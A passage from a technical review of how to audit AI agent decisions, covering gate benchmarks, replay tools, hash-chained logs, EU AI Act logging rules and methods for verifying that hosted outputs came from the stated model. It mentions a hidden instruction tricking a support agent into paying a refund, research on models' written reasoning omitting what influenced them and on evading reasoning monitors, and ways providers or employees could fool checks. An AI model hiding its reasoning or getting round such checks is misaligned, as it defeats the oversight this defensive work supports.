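One of the small models in the deletion test also repeated a mistake. The rule required escalating any difference of 1,000 cents or more. The model found a difference of 2,000 cents but answered "investigate" in all three runs, following the same path each time.

*DFAH-Bench* examines this problem more closely with gates, which are programs that check an action before an agent carries it out. A gate can allow the action, block it, or send it for review if some of the evidence is missing. Suppose a bank's agent proposes giving a customer a referral bonus, and the offer ends on a known date. If the gate doesn't have today's date, it should send the bonus for review. Even if it allowed the bonus ten times in a row, it would still have no evidence that the offer was open.

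Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations, each with a correct answer under explicit rules, and tested two gates on each situation three times. One gate was DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a general language model, and the other was Jev, a commercial service that picks from a fixed list of answers.

| | DeepSeek gate | Jev gate |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement across repeats | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Answers that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
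| Situations with the same wrong answer every time | 9 | 46 |
| Allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Blocked although permitted | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |

The Jev gate was more consistent than the DeepSeek gate but much less accurate. A buyer who chose between them on repeatability alone would pick the worse one for these rules. However, the Jev gate never allowed a forbidden action, while the DeepSeek gate did so twice in 103 answers.

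The gate's decision can also depend on how the agent argues for its action. In a separate test on one referral case, the Jev gate allowed an expired offer in 18 of 20 requests when its input included the agent's written reasoning, and in 1 of 20 when it didn't. Removing the reasoning also made the input shorter, so the content of the reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

In a simulated bank, agents with a gate finished fewer tasks than agents with only basic structural checks. Out of 270 attempts in each group, agents with only the structural checks completed 121, those with the DeepSeek gate 81 and those with the Jev gate 70. Between 7 and 10 attempts per group had an unknown outcome, too few to change the order. This does not show that the gates made the bank less safe, because Khatchadourian has no independent labels for which blocked actions were right. Many refusals were also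 caused by a size limit rather than by a gate's judgement. Of 916 actions that the DeepSeek gate should have judged, 259 came with more text than the system would accept and never reached the gate. In 71 attempts the agent ran out of chances after three refusals, and in 67 of those the size limit had caused every refusal.

### What replay tools do

Tools that offer "replay" do at least four different things.

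| Kind of replay | Does the model run again? | Do the tools run again? | What the bank could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the record | No | No | What the recorder kept about the dismissal |
| Rerunning with recorded responses | No | Not if the record holds their results | Whether the surrounding program still handles the same responses in the same way |
| Live rerun | Yes | Yes | What the agent does with the alert today |
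| Changing one step | Yes, from that step on | Yes, or a simulation of them | Whether that step affected the verdict |

Rerunning an agent with recorded responses gives no evidence that the model would decide the same way again. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a system whose strict mode returns a stored result only if the request matches the record, and otherwise stops. In 155 tests, strict mode never called the outside operation. Syed and Silaghi state that the system replays recorded results and does not repeat a hosted model's sampling.

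Arguments alone aren't enough to match a request to the right stored result, because an agent might look up the same account balance before and after a payment, and the correct answers would differ. Pollard therefore identifies each step by its input and the chain of steps that led to it. For comparison, Syed and Silaghi tested a store that matched requests by arguments alone, and it reused a result from the wrong history 930 times.

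A live rerun is riskier because the agent may repeat actions as well as lookups. If the bank's agent can release payments, a rerun could send the €40,000 again. NovaFabric sorts tools by what they can change and requires the operator's permission to run any that can write to other systems.

NovaFabric's own documents use the same replay terms with different meanings. In the September paper, "exact" replay runs the agent again with the same model weights, software, data and environment, and does not start if it can't confirm them. *NovaFabric* promises identical output only if the original run was deterministic. A technical report from October 2026, also called *NovaFabric*, describes a later release in which "exact" replay only checks whether a run is eligible for exact repetition, without running anything. A run is eligible if its environment was locked and every model call had a seed. It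 could pass this check and still not repeat, because a seed does not control the rounding differences caused by other customers' requests. "Semantic" replay in the September paper ran a model, possibly a different one, and had a judge model compare the meaning of the answers. In the later release, it compares the text of recorded responses without running a model.

In the September evaluation, the mode that uses recorded responses made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two runs finished within five minutes. The other eight got stuck trying to reach real machines because the software substituted stored responses for model calls but not for tool calls. According to the October report, the mode now also supplies recorded results for many tools, and by default it ends in an error if the program requests something missing from the record or leaves a recorded response unused.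 The report contains no new experiments and leaves a new test of tool replay to future work.

### Changing one step

A bank that wants to know why its agent dismissed the alert has to do more than repeat the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) returns the agent to a chosen step, lets it decide again and continues the run to the end, repeating this many times. If most of the new runs end in "investigate", that step mattered. The user can also force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier text or switch to another model. For instance, the bank could insert a sanctions match and count how often the agent still dismisses the alert.

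This requires the tool to rebuild the exact state before the chosen step. Hosted models vary even at temperature zero, so Shah does not claim that the replay is reproducible. Instead, the tool reports a match rate, which is how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. If the match rate were 70%, the bank would know that some of the changes it sees may be unrelated to its intervention. Shah observed exact replay with a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, but gives no match rate for any hosted model.

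Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step where deciding again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In one example, a hidden instruction tricks a customer-support agent into paying a refund. The last such step is the one where the agent decides to pay, one step before it calls the refund tool.

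Sometimes two steps cause a failure together. Shah built an artificial run in which the outcome is bad only if both of two steps go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent decides again. Starting from a run where both went wrong, redoing the first step also redoes the second, so the probability of a bad outcome falls from 1 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a drop of 0.91. Redoing only the second step lowers it by 0.7. Adding the two drops would count much of the effect twice. Shah instead averages each step's contribution over the possible combinations of steps held fixed, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. The estimates for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value of 0.455 each (half of the 0.91 drop), and the estimate for a third step that had no effect was about zero.

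These checks used artificial runs with known causes, and the demonstrations used simulated tools. The method doesn't cover real tools with side effects, so the bank would first have to build test copies of its sanctions check, customer records and payment system.

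## What can an audit trail prove?

Every kind of replay starts from a record of the original run. If someone at the bank has altered the record of the €40,000 payment, an investigator who replays it will study events that never happened. An ordinary log gives little protection, because it can be edited like any other file. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article on overseeing automated decisions, notes that intruders commonly rewrite logs to hide what they did. A hash chain makes many such changes detectable.

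### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, which Ojewale and colleagues use in their audit-trail software, produces a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash. In a hash chain, the logging software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

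A toy version is small enough to check by hand, though far too weak for real use. Each entry's text corresponds to a three-digit code. Multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the code and keeping the last three digits gives the entry's hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert received, €40,000 | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
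| 2. Sanctions check on the company: no match | 205 | 7 × 412 + 205 = 3089 | 089 |
| 3. Verdict: dismiss | 638 | 7 × 89 + 638 = 1261 | 261 |

After the payment comes to light, an employee wants it to look as if the agent had also checked the company's owner. He changes entry 2 to "Sanctions check on the company and its owner: no match", which has the code 731. An auditor who recalculates the hash gets 7 × 412 + 731 = 3615, whose last three digits are 615, but the log has 089. If the employee replaces 089 with 615, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches, because 7 × 615 + 638 = 4943 gives 943 and the log has 261. To hide the edit, he has to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

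### What the chain misses

He can do that, because the formula is public and an ordinary computer can recalculate a million real hashes in seconds. The rebuilt chain of 412, 615 and 943 is valid, and only someone who had kept the old final hash, 261, would notice the change.

Deleting the end of the log is even easier. Without entry 3, the remaining hashes, 412 and 089, are still correct. An auditor can't detect missing entries at the end without knowing how many there should be or what the last hash was. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can recalculate the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but without that information, recalculating it can reveal a missing entry only if the entry came from the middle.

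The chain also can't show events that the software never recorded, such as the missing calls in Khatchadourian's deletion test. And if the sanctions tool timed out and the software wrote "no match", the chain would preserve a false entry.

Digital signatures solve part of the problem. They let a reader check that the holder of a particular secret key wrote an entry, so an employee without the key can't rebuild the chain. But the bank holds the key, and a customer in a dispute with the bank may worry about the bank as much as about a rogue employee.

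### Keeping a copy elsewhere

One remedy is external anchoring, which means giving the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. Ojewale and colleagues suggest timestamping or transparency services. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing such values in a newspaper or in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The outside party needs only the latest hash, 261, not the log.

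| What happened | Chain alone | Chain and an outside copy of the latest hash |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited an entry but left the hashes | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edited an entry and rebuilt the chain | Missed | Detected if the entry is older than the copy |
| Someone deleted the last entries | Missed | Detected if the entries are older than the copy |
| The software never recorded an event | Missed | Missed |
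| The software recorded something false | Missed | Missed |

The interval between hashes matters because, if the bank sends its hash out at midnight, it has fifteen hours to rewrite a dismissal made at nine in the morning.

The last two rows of the table require separate custody, where another party keeps its own record of the events, such as the sanctions database's log of searches. Sending log entries to a restricted remote system, which Kroll and colleagues describe as general practice for sensitive actions, protects them from an intruder on the original machine. It does not fill gaps in the log, because the remote system receives only what the agent's software sends. Even with separate custody, the two organisations could agree to falsify both records, though this is harder to arrange than an edit by one employee.

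### What the record has to contain

An authentic log can still be too thin to explain a decision. For the €40,000 payment, an investigator would need at least the following.

| Item | What the investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and the surrounding program | Whether this was the system the bank had approved |
| The full text sent to the model, including its standing instructions | What information the agent had |
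| Each tool call's arguments and result, including failed attempts | Which names the agent looked up, and what came back |
| Temperature, seed and other settings | Whether chance could have changed the verdict |
| The agent's identity and its permissions at that moment | Whether it was allowed to clear a payment of this size |
| Human approvals, with names, reasons and conditions | Who let the agent dismiss alerts without review |

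Permissions are easy to record badly. The bank's January policy may limit the agent to small payments, while a temporary exception in March gave it wider access. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that the log should show the permissions in force when the agent acted. It also recommends that a separate layer of software, rather than the model, decide whether each sensitive action is allowed and record which version of the policy it applied. As a simple test, the article suggests choosing one consequential action that an agent took last week and trying to account for it using only existing records.

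The full text and the tool results are the most useful records for reconstruction and also the most intrusive, because they contain the customer's name, accounts and payments. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum and preferring metadata to raw text, so their software stores hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that a text the bank later produces is the original, but if the bank didn't keep the text, nobody can recover it from the hash.

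Hashing doesn't reliably protect privacy either. The agent has only three possible verdicts, so anyone who sees a verdict's hash can hash all three words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this.

Data protection law may eventually require the bank to delete the customer's data, but deleting it from a hash chain breaks the chain. A common solution is to put only the hash in the chain and keep the text in a separate store with stricter access. The bank can then delete the text without breaking the chain. Nobody can reconstruct the decision after that, so the retention period should depend on how late complaints tend to arrive.

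Storage is a smaller problem for a system like the bank's. At 200 kilobytes of text per alert, its 40,000 alerts a year would take up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Larger services can generate millions of records, and Ojewale and colleagues expect auditors to need tools that summarise them and flag anomalies.

### A design without a field test

Ojewale and colleagues' design has three layers. The first captures events with small pieces of code attached to training programs, deployment tools and web servers. The second stores the events in a hash chain. The third lets an auditor check the chain, pick out the events for one model or deployment, and export them as evidence.

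The design differs from ordinary technical logging mainly in how it records people's decisions. When a manager approves a model, waives a control or attests that a licence permits some use, the software adds the decision to the same chain as the technical events, with the person's name and reasons. The shared format allows automatic checks. For example, if a regulator required an approval before every completed deployment of a high-risk system, a program could search the log for deployments without one.

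Companies that don't want to share their logs could publish signed references to individual events, along with a few harmless details such as a version number. A bank could then verify, without seeing its supplier's training data, that the supplier had recorded an evaluation of the model.

The researchers built part of this design as an open-source Python library. It records training runs, datasets, web requests and human approvals, and it can report the first entry whose hash doesn't fit. They describe how such a trail would help in two invented cases, the mortgage assistant and a hospital tool that drafts doctors' notes. They call the overhead modest but give no measurements, and they report no trial with auditors or companies. They leave to future research whether people behave differently when an audit trail exists. The work therefore shows that engineers can build an audit trail fairly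 easily, but not whether it reduces harm.

### Showing that everyone got the same rule

When a bank blocks a customer's payment, she might suspect that it applied a special rule to her. The bank could answer by publishing its rule, but that would also reveal the rule to money launderers. Kroll and colleagues proposed a way to answer her without publishing it.

"Accountable Algorithms" sets out four requirements for what it calls procedural regularity. The organisation must use the same rule for each decision. It must fix and record the rule before it knows whom the decisions will concern. Anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce the decision. And if the rule involves chance, no interested party may control the random numbers.

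The main tool is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The bank computes a short value from its rule and publishes it. Nobody can work out the rule from the value, and the bank can't later present a different rule that fits it. To open the envelope, the bank reveals the rule and a secret key that it generated with the commitment.

For each alert, the bank makes two more commitments, one to the inputs and one to the verdict. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. Here, the statement is that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed verdict. If the proofs for all customers refer to the same commitment to the rule, everyone can see that the bank used one rule. A court can still order the bank to reveal the rule, inputs and verdicts.

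With commitments alone, the bank could seal meaningless data or claim to have lost the key. A court would then know that something was wrong but not what, and it might have to assume the worst. Zero-knowledge proofs solve this problem because the bank can't produce a valid proof from meaningless data. But the bank can still apply a bad rule consistently to everybody. A rule that checks companies and ignores their owners would pass all these tests, and Kroll and colleagues accept that verification does not make a specification lawful or good policy.

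The requirement about chance matters more for language models than it did for most decision software in 2017. Kroll and colleagues warn that a corrupt official could rerun a random process until it gives the result he wants. Suppose the agent dismisses a particular alert one time in ten. An employee who runs the agent on that alert twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one dismissal (1 − 0.9²⁰), and can then log only that run. The entry would be authentic, because the agent did return "dismiss".

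To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues would derive all the random numbers from one recorded seed, taken from a source outside the organisation's control, such as a public dice roll. For a language model, the bank would also need to run the model deterministically, since a seed does not control rounding. A zero-knowledge proof for a model with billions of weights also takes far more computation than one for a short written rule.

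### Recorded reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written reasoning may not be why they made the decision. The bank's log might contain the sentence "The company is not on the sanctions list and the risk score is low, so I will dismiss the alert." If the log is authentic, it proves that the model wrote this, but not that the model dismissed the alert for those reasons, because something else in its input could have shaped both the verdict and the justification.

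In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was included, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A reviewer who relied on Claude's written reasoning would have missed the influence about three times out of four.

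*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found far lower rates with a test that planted no hints. The researchers asked models whether one thing was larger than another, and separately asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that the argument came after the answer. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

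Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks unreliable in the first study and almost perfect in the second because the studies measure different things. The second test detects a problem only when a model contradicts itself, so it can miss a consistent influence that the model never mentions. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so their exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for current models.

Written reasoning is probably more informative for difficult tasks. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps has to do much of its reasoning in the text. An agent that traces payments through six companies may therefore leave a more trustworthy account than one that reads a risk score and adds a one-sentence justification.

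The Infosecurity Magazine article says records should show whether an input influenced a decision. A log can show only that the agent received the input. Establishing its influence requires rerunning the decision with changes, as Shah describes. Ojewale and colleagues more cautiously state that audit trails establish the order of events but not their causes.

### What European law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation in use.

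This leaves companies a lot of freedom, and the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. They don't have to include inputs that led to no match, although the bank's problem with the sanctioned man was a missed match.

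Article 19, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks must keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, according to the copy of Article 26 published by Cyberday, a compliance software company. Where only the six-month minimum applies, a customer who complains after eight months may find that the company has lawfully deleted the log.

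None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline for Annex III. The Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses, so the bank's lending software would probably count as high-risk, while its agent for payment alerts might not.

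Older systems, such as a credit-scoring system that a bank introduces before December 2027, are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, order companies it directly supervises to retain all the data and documents it needs to check their compliance.

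The three articles do not require decisions to be reproducible. Article 12 requires a "level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the resulting logs. A company could comply even if its system gave a different answer on every rerun, as long as the system recorded the relevant events. Kroll and colleagues' third requirement, that others can reproduce each decision from the rule and the inputs, is therefore stricter than the Act.

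A technical standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may eventually make the logging duty more specific. Voting on a draft closed in February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft, the last stage before publication. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, already gives the international standard a 2026 number but still lists the European version as a final draft. The European version is planned for publication in June 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. The standard's published scope covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, but does not mention reproducing decisions.

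## Can an outsider check that a recorded output came from the stated model?

An authentic log can still list the wrong model. When a bank uses a hosted model, its software sends a model name with each request and copies that name into the log. If the provider ran a cheaper model, or ran the right one with a fault, a hash chain will preserve the misleading entry.

Providers can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits, and a customer who sees only text may not notice. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the developer's weights. Such mismatches can come from honest mistakes as well as from cheating.

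### Two cases of faulty service

Many companies host Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool calls from some of these hosts were only 61–72% similar to those from a reference version. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd test scores for a later version, K2 Thinking, to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot also found widespread differences between other companies' services and its own. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* points to another innocent cause, outdated versions of the template that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads.

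Moonshot now publishes tests that hosts and customers can run. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so it's more useful for approving a host than for checking a particular decision.

The second case involved a developer's own service. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 initially and 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could remove the most probable token from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations. Anthropic traces the second and third to different causes, although Karvonen and colleagues describe them as a single bug.

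Users began complaining in early August. The company did not start investigating until late that month, because the first complaints looked like normal variation and its own tests had missed the problem. A customer's log from those weeks would still have listed the correct model.

### Comparing tokens under the same noise

An outsider with the model's weights could run the input again and compare the texts, but unless both sides use the same deterministic set-up, rounding will make the texts differ even when the recorded output did come from the stated model. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to allow for small numerical differences and still detect large ones.

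The method relies on how vLLM and most other modern engines sample tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, the engine generates a random number from the Gumbel distribution, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's score. It then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. Anyone who has the seed can recreate the random numbers.

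To check a response, the verifier passes the whole text, both input and recorded output, through its own copy of the model. It gets the scores for every position at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text. It also always continues from the recorded text, so one flipped token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. At each position, the verifier adds the same noise as the provider and measures how far the recorded token falls short of the winner:

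shortfall = maxᵢ (uᵢ + τgᵢ) − (u_c + τg_c)

Here uᵢ is the verifier's score for token i, gᵢ is the noise, τ is the temperature, and c is the recorded token. Suppose τ is 1 and the bank's agent is about to write its verdict.

| Token | Verifier's score | Shared noise | Total | Shortfall if the log has this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dismiss | 2.00 | −0.20 | 1.80 | 0.05 |
| investigate | 1.40 | 0.45 | 1.85 | 0 |
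| escalate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.45 |

The verifier expects "investigate". If the log has "dismiss", the shortfall is only 0.05, and rounding could explain it. An honest provider whose chips gave scores of 2.04 and 1.38 for the first two tokens would have produced "dismiss". If the log has "escalate", the shortfall is 1.45, and rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

A single odd token is weak evidence, so the verifier caps extreme values, averages the shortfalls over many tokens and compares the result with averages from set-ups known to run the stated model.

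### How well it works

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, each in nine configurations. They report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the verifier, although their detailed results include honest set-ups at 97% and 95%. A high match rate isn't strong evidence, and the size of the shortfalls is more informative. Models quantised to 4 bits still matched on 92–93% of tokens, and honest models with the wrong seed matched on 76–85%, because one token is often so much more probable than the others that the noise doesn't change which is chosen.

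The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random batch of tokens from a faulty set-up scores worse than a random batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of honest batches, the corresponding figure was 0.977, rising to 1.000 with 1,000 tokens.

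With a single token, the AUC was 0.53. The bank could therefore use this method to check a month of alerts, but it would learn almost nothing about a one-word verdict on one alert.

When the provider and verifier used different types of GPU, results hardly changed for the two smaller models but were weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B. For that model, the researchers pooled honest results from two GPU types, which widened the range of scores that counted as normal. Token-DiFR then could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. It also missed a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Matching the hardware made both detectable. Counting only the largest shortfalls also made the bug detectable.

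One honest set-up ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with different software, and its answers deviated from the reference more than those of a version quantised to 8 bits. The researchers left it out of their main baseline, reasoning that users must decide for themselves whether such a difference is acceptable. The test therefore depends partly on what the verifier chooses to call honest.

They also tried the method on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the reference, and Silicon Flow's resembled an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. The other three deviated more, but at least two used an older chat template that probably explains much of the difference. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so they didn't need a shared seed. A dishonest provider could pass this kind of check by serving the stated model only when a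 customer asks for temperature zero.

### Why the seed matters

Without the seed, a verifier can check only whether a text looks typical of the model. One common measure is the average probability the model gives to the recorded tokens. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this measure by adjusting a quantised model's temperature until its average matched the original model's. Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model, because changing the average doesn't make each token fit the random noise generated from the seed.

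The provider should not be able to choose the seed after seeing the alert, because it could keep trying seeds until it got "dismiss", like the employee who reruns the agent and logs only the run he wanted. Letting the customer set a seed with each request would be safer, and the researchers recommend that hosts offer this option.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

If a bank needs to check a short answer, it can get more information from the model's activations, the internal numbers the model calculates before producing its scores. TOPLOC, an earlier method that Karvonen and colleagues use for comparison, stores the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activations by a random matrix to compress thousands of numbers into a handful. The provider sends this fingerprint with the output. The verifier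 runs the same text through its own copy of the model, compresses the activations in the same way and measures the distance between the two fingerprints.

Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25–75% less data, often under one byte per token.

However, a fingerprint can match even if the model did not write the text. Suppose a provider's employee types "dismiss" and then runs the stated model over the alert and the typed word. The activations will be genuine, so the fingerprint will match, even if the model would have written "escalate". Karvonen and colleagues call such a match a proof of reconstructability, because it shows only that the model has these activations when it reads this text. Token-DiFR with an agreed seed could expose the substitution, because the verifier can see which token the model would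 have chosen.

Fingerprints are still useful against a provider that only wants to save money. To forge them, it has to run the correct model over every text, which removes much of the saving.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Token-DiFR and activation fingerprints require the weights, so customers can't use them on closed models such as Claude. A customer can check a zero-knowledge proof without having the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, as the bank could for its decision rule. It can then prove with each response that the committed weights produce that output from the given input. The customer learns nothing else about the weights.

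A verifier can check a calculation without repeating it. Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, which can be checked with a standard shortcut. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns. Calculating the product in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes three million multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models use a more elaborate random check, called sumcheck, together with cryptographic commitments so that the verifier never needs the matrices.

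The provider has to do much more computation. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *IMMACULATE* that existing systems restrict the model to whole-number arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern GPUs. The proof covers the whole-number version, so the provider also has to answer customers with that version.

In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an extrapolation that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove if the provider proved each token separately. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time of 388 seconds for zkLLM on the smaller Llama-2-7B. Checking that proof took 2.4 seconds.

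*Sable* (2026) reports much shorter proving times of 22.6 to 24.3 milliseconds per token on one GPU, or about a minute and a half for a text of some 4,000 tokens. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The model generated only 16 of those tokens and the rest were the prompt, but this is similar to an agent that reads a long file and returns a short verdict. Each 4,000-token proof cost 6.4 cents in rented GPU time. At that price, the bank could prove the model's outputs for all 40,000 of its yearly alerts for about $2,600, though a larger model would cost more.

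The models and hardware differ, so these figures don't show how much faster the technique itself has become. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures several systems but doesn't rank them, because its purpose is to show where the computational overhead arises. One of its own tests, on an ordinary processor, proved 57 tokens a minute for a very small model with 0.27 billion parameters. Some published figures are projections. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, measured small parts of a model and extrapolated to the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

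Some protocols need less computation but make compromises. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes one that commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through the network. The proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes, and reveals some of the weights. A single check could also miss a fault elsewhere in the network.

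### Hardware attestation

A provider can also run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

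This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Guo and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 GPU. They also note that only certain Nvidia GPUs support it, so a provider that runs its models on other chips, such as Google's, would have to rebuild much of its system.

The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer to have designed the protected area well and kept the keys safe, because anyone who extracted a key could sign false reports. The customer also has to trust whoever approved the software, because attestation identifies a program without showing that it works correctly. If Anthropic's servers had supported attestation in August 2025, they could have produced valid reports for software that contained the compiler bug.

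### Auditing a sample of requests

A provider that cheats to save money has to do it often, so an auditor doesn't need a proof for every response. Guo and colleagues built IMMACULATE on this idea. The provider commits in advance to a high-precision version of its model, and with each response it commits to the scores used to choose the tokens. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and reveals its identity only after receiving the answers. The provider must then prove how far the committed scores were from those of the high-precision model.

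When the provider runs the model as stated, rounding rarely produces large differences. With LLaMA3-70B, the difference exceeded the researchers' threshold on 0.017% of tokens in normal use, 1.7% when the provider used 8-bit numbers, and 11% when it substituted the much smaller LLaMA3-8B.

The system must almost never flag an honest provider's responses, so it detects few individual cases of quantisation. Across the models and datasets, it flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of the 8-bit responses, compared with 42% to 99% of those from a substituted model. Even a 1% detection rate can expose a cheating provider over many audits. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and an audit of a dishonest response has a 1% chance of detecting the cheating, a random audit has a 0.1% chance of detecting it. After about 3,000 audits, the chance of at least one detection is 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

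The commitments reduced the provider's throughput by no more than about 1%. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as normal, but the provider would have to produce proofs for fewer than one request in 100,000. The researchers tested only a few thousand requests, so they used a statistical model of rare events to estimate the rate of false accusations, which was also below one in 100,000.

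The prototype ran the audited calculations inside a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor, although the abstract describes the method as working "without trusted hardware". The measured overhead is therefore for a setup that requires trusting Intel. A version with zero-knowledge proofs would remove that requirement but would probably add more overhead to each audit.

Random audits are designed to catch a provider that cheats regularly. If someone tampered only with the answer about the €40,000 payment, the auditor's own requests would not reveal it. The bank could ask for a proof of that answer, as long as it asked before the provider deleted the stored scores.

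### Identifying a model by its favourite numbers

Bruckner identifies a model by how it picks random numbers, which requires neither the weights nor the provider's help. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. When he asked thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Llama 3.3 tended towards 53 and Claude Sonnet 5 towards 47.

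He put ten such questions to 165 models in four languages, which took about 326,000 requests and cost $34. To test whether a service runs the stated model, he compares its answers with those from a source he trusts, such as the developer's own service. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at one setting the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts the same share of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%.

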